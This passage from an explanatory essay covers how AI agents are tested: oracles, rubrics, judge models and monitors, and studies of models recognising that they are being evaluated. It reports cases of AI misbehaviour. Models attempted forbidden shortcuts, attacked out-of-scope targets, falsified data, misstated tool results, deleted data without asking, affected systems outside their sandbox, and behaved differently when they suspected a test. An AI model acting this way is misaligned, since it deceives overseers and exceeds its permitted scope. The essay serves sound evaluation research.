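Engineers can apply the same framework to an agent that works only with software, such as one that answers email or fixes code. The tests don't need to simulate physical conditions such as tyres or rain, and they can often use the same programs as the real job. The harder parts are defining success, because people describe these tasks in ordinary language, and making sure the agent doesn't behave well only because it has recognised a test.

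### A simulated office task

Suppose a manager at a simulated company asks an agent to "send Anna the third-quarter figures". One Anna works in the company's accounts department and another works for a customer. The folder holds both a public summary and a confidential spreadsheet, and the accounts department needs the spreadsheet.

In Sifakis's terms, the system under test is the language model and the program that lets it use tools. The context includes the email server, the access permissions and any simulated colleagues who reply. The test case is the manager's request plus the initial contents of the folder and mailboxes, and the run is the sequence of messages and file changes that follows.

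The oracle can be a short program that reads the outbox and checks that the spreadsheet never left the company. An agent that sends nothing would pass this check, so a second one must confirm that the right Anna received the right file. A coverage function might measure how many combinations of ambiguous names, similar files, missing permissions and tool failures the tests include. The simplest score is the share of runs that pass both checks. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so engineers have to repeat each test case, as they do when a driving simulator's results vary between runs.

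OpenAI ran tests of this kind on GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, and published the results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The agents worked in email, messaging, sales and other workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely, as in critical configuration testing. The table gives the share of runs with each kind of unwanted outcome for Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The "policy" is a set of instructions on when the agent should ask the user for approval.

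| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate without any change to the model, so testing a model without its usual instructions reveals little about the product people use. OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, so these figures do not measure how often the models fail at ordinary office work.

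### Sifakis's objection

Sifakis judged in 2023 that testing gives no objective evidence about ChatGPT, because open conversation has neither a precise definition of success nor a representative sample. Success is easier to define for agents, because a program can inspect what they do to files and accounts. In SWE-Bench, a widely used coding benchmark, an agent must fix a real fault in a piece of software, and the oracle runs the software's own tests. Such checks can still miss part of what the user wanted, so an agent can pass even if it removes a feature that no test covers.

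For tasks without a checkable result, such as explaining a diagnosis, testers often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that each earn points. A rubric replaces one vague property with many narrower ones, but it can reward the wrong thing, such as length. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol 55.6, but GPT-5.5's answers were about 30% longer, which gave them more chances to meet the criteria. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. This adjustment puts Sol ahead, 57.0 to 56.5, so the ranking depends on a judgment about how much length should count.

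The judge that applies the criteria is often another language model, and such judges do not always agree with one another or with themselves. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave language models records of conversations and agent runs and asked in several ways whether each record came from a test. For two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified the records as tests when asked about the motive behind the task, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked where the record came from. The researchers meant both questions to measure the same thing, though the two are not quite equivalent. On most records from one of these benchmarks, a set of realistic professional tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to judge by how realistic the task was, while judges from Anthropic and Google relied on explicit signs of a test. Judges may well agree more often on more ordinary questions, such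 as whether an agent deleted a file.

Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when the misbehaviour it looks for is rare. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless runs, and real misbehaviour occurs in 1 run out of 50,000, five of every six flags are false. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and every flag at level 4 has been a false alarm, except in tests that staged such behaviour.

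Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so testers can observe more than inputs and outputs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, count a reply as a fabrication if the model presents something as true while its written reasoning indicates otherwise. This comes close to testing intention, but it works only if the reasoning is candid. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information.

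The lack of a representative sample is also less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. A developer needs a sample only of what people ask of its own product, not of all language, and it may have records of millions of such requests. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, argue that when test cases are drawn at random from these records, coverage depends largely on the sample size and on having a judge sensitive enough to notice misbehaviour. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations still has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, and old records do not show what people will ask once the product has new features.

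Benchmarks offer a weaker kind of reproducibility. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that five of GPT-4.1's benchmark scores predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.3 points. Different benchmarks therefore seem to measure much the same thing, which may not be how well a model works in an actual office.

### Models that recognise a test

Software may behave differently in a test than in use, unlike a steel beam, which bends the same way in a laboratory as in a bridge. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model can behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to, because its next action can depend on anything in its input, including signs of a test that it learned to recognize in training.

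*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham et al., 2025) reports the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench*, the researchers asked nine leading models which of 1,000 records from 61 sources came from tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 50%. The best scores were 83% overall and 95% on records of agents' runs.

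*EvalDetectBench* repeats the experiment with 746 records and 12 newer models, which scored between 76% and 89%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models are also better at detecting tests.

These studies partly measure writing style. Li and Ochwang'i's team had six models judge real conversations that the same six had produced. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most like real use. Which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, when ideally it would explain none. A model can therefore look better or worse at spotting tests depending on which models' conversations the researchers collected.

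Ordinary tests are very easy for a model to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own runs, it labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from each type of conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often mundane, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

These figures measure what a model can do when asked. Testers also count how often a model mentions unprompted in its reasoning that it may be in a test. This count probably underestimates how often models recognise tests, since a model may do so without writing it down. GPT-5.2 mentioned it in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of tests for scheming and cheating. When Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI systems, tested GPT-6 Astra, the rate was 41.1%, rising to 50.6% when the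 model had the most time to reason. GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7% at the setting with less reasoning time. Anthropic also reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A test can still be informative when the agent recognises it as a test. Recognition can make tests of what an agent *tends* to do much less informative, but it undermines tests of what the agent *can* do mainly if the agent deliberately underperforms or exploits the test. Similarly, a driving examiner can find out whether a learner can park even though the learner knows the examiner is watching, but learns much less about whether the learner will speed next week.

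*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's internal representation of being tested from what it expresses or does about it. OpenAI similarly uses *metagaming* for any reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the model, and *oversight gaming* for cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Another model reads the reasoning and decides which term applies. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement cannot establish that the reasoning caused the action, because the model might have acted the same way without it.

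OpenAI gave its models extremely hard security exercises with a forbidden shortcut available. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt at the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the situation was contrived and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half the runs. OpenAI replies in the system card that most of this reasoning concerned whether the exercise was deliberately impossible. A model can suspect that an exercise is impossible without realising that the shortcut is bait. Still, the result alone can't rule out that Astra held back for reasons that would not apply in real work.

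Recognizing a test can also make an agent look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute ran Astra through simulated security exercises, and in 60 of 499 runs Astra attacked targets outside its assigned scope. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and it sometimes correctly pointed to flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the failures are weak evidence of how it would behave on real systems. But a model could also reach that conclusion wrongly. The Institute notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers went out of scope after stating that parts of a real environment were simulated.

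The best way to isolate the effect of test awareness on a model's behavior would be to change only that awareness. Anthropic tried something close to this with Claude Mythos Preview by suppressing internal signals associated with awareness of being tested or monitored. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that model's system card, the model then cooperated more with misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Ordinary tests may therefore overstate how well such a model resists misuse. The suppression may also have affected other things in the model, so the evidence is only suggestive.

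Some testers have responded by discounting their own results. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic did not publish full results from three extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three as tests. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. It does not regard such low rates as substantial evidence either way, given Astra's awareness of being tested and the three days available for testing. METR, an independent evaluator, also gave little weight to artificial tests of models' tendencies in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached, but knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where one had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

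### Predicting behaviour after release

Williams and colleagues avoid most of the signs of a test by starting from real conversations. They take a conversation between a user and the current model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Judges then count how often the new model misbehaves in these replies, and that rate is the forecast. On all three of the study's measures of test awareness, the rates in these simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real ones.

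They also did what an operator of self-driving cars ought to do, and recorded their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT models, with 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team saw the results. Here are some of the revised forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

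| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting known falsehoods as fact | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast is impressive because the rate had tripled and the simulation predicted the increase. The last forecast is wrong by a factor of 21. Chance can't explain that error, since 35.2 per 100,000 is roughly 250 cases in the 700,000 conversations sampled.

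For disallowed content, such as hate or advice on violence, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble before, got 7 right. But on the statistical measure chosen in advance, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. They beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed most, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours selected because they changed.

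An earlier version of the analysis slightly favoured the simulation. The researchers then noticed that they had miscopied the previous model's rate of known falsehoods as 74 instead of 267.7. The error had made the rival forecast look worse than it was.

To find out where the errors came from, the team had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that real users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. Because the model had actually received these requests, any remaining difference from the actual rates had to come from the simulated environment, the equivalent of a driving simulator. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, and without its contribution the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The sample of requests, the equivalent of driving situations, was therefore fairly good. The researchers suspect that the main fault in the environment was generating replies with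 different software from the live product, which they have since corrected.

Outsiders can try a cruder version of the simulation with public data. When the team repeated it with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because each action depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past responses and read-only access to some services. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model compared a real and a simulated continuation and had to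 pick the real one. It mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is close to the rate expected from guessing. However, both the judge and the imitation tools were based on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed flaws that another model would notice.

A simulated world may also fail to contain the agents tested in it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation in which METR and Redwood Research found that agents under test in July 2026 affected systems outside their test environment.

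For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 of Sol's. This is a 53% reduction (95% confidence interval roughly 30% to 69%). The simulation was less convincing than the earlier one. It fooled the judge 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. Stated awareness of a test therefore does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still might.

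OpenAI published these figures on the day it released Astra, before anyone could compare them with the model's behaviour in general use. It warns that they are better evidence of Astra's risks inside the company than outside it. The monitor flagged neither model at level 4, the level for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule for failure-free records, 54,218 runs without a level 4 flag show only that such actions occur in fewer than about 1 in 18,000 tasks of this kind, and only if the monitor would have caught them.
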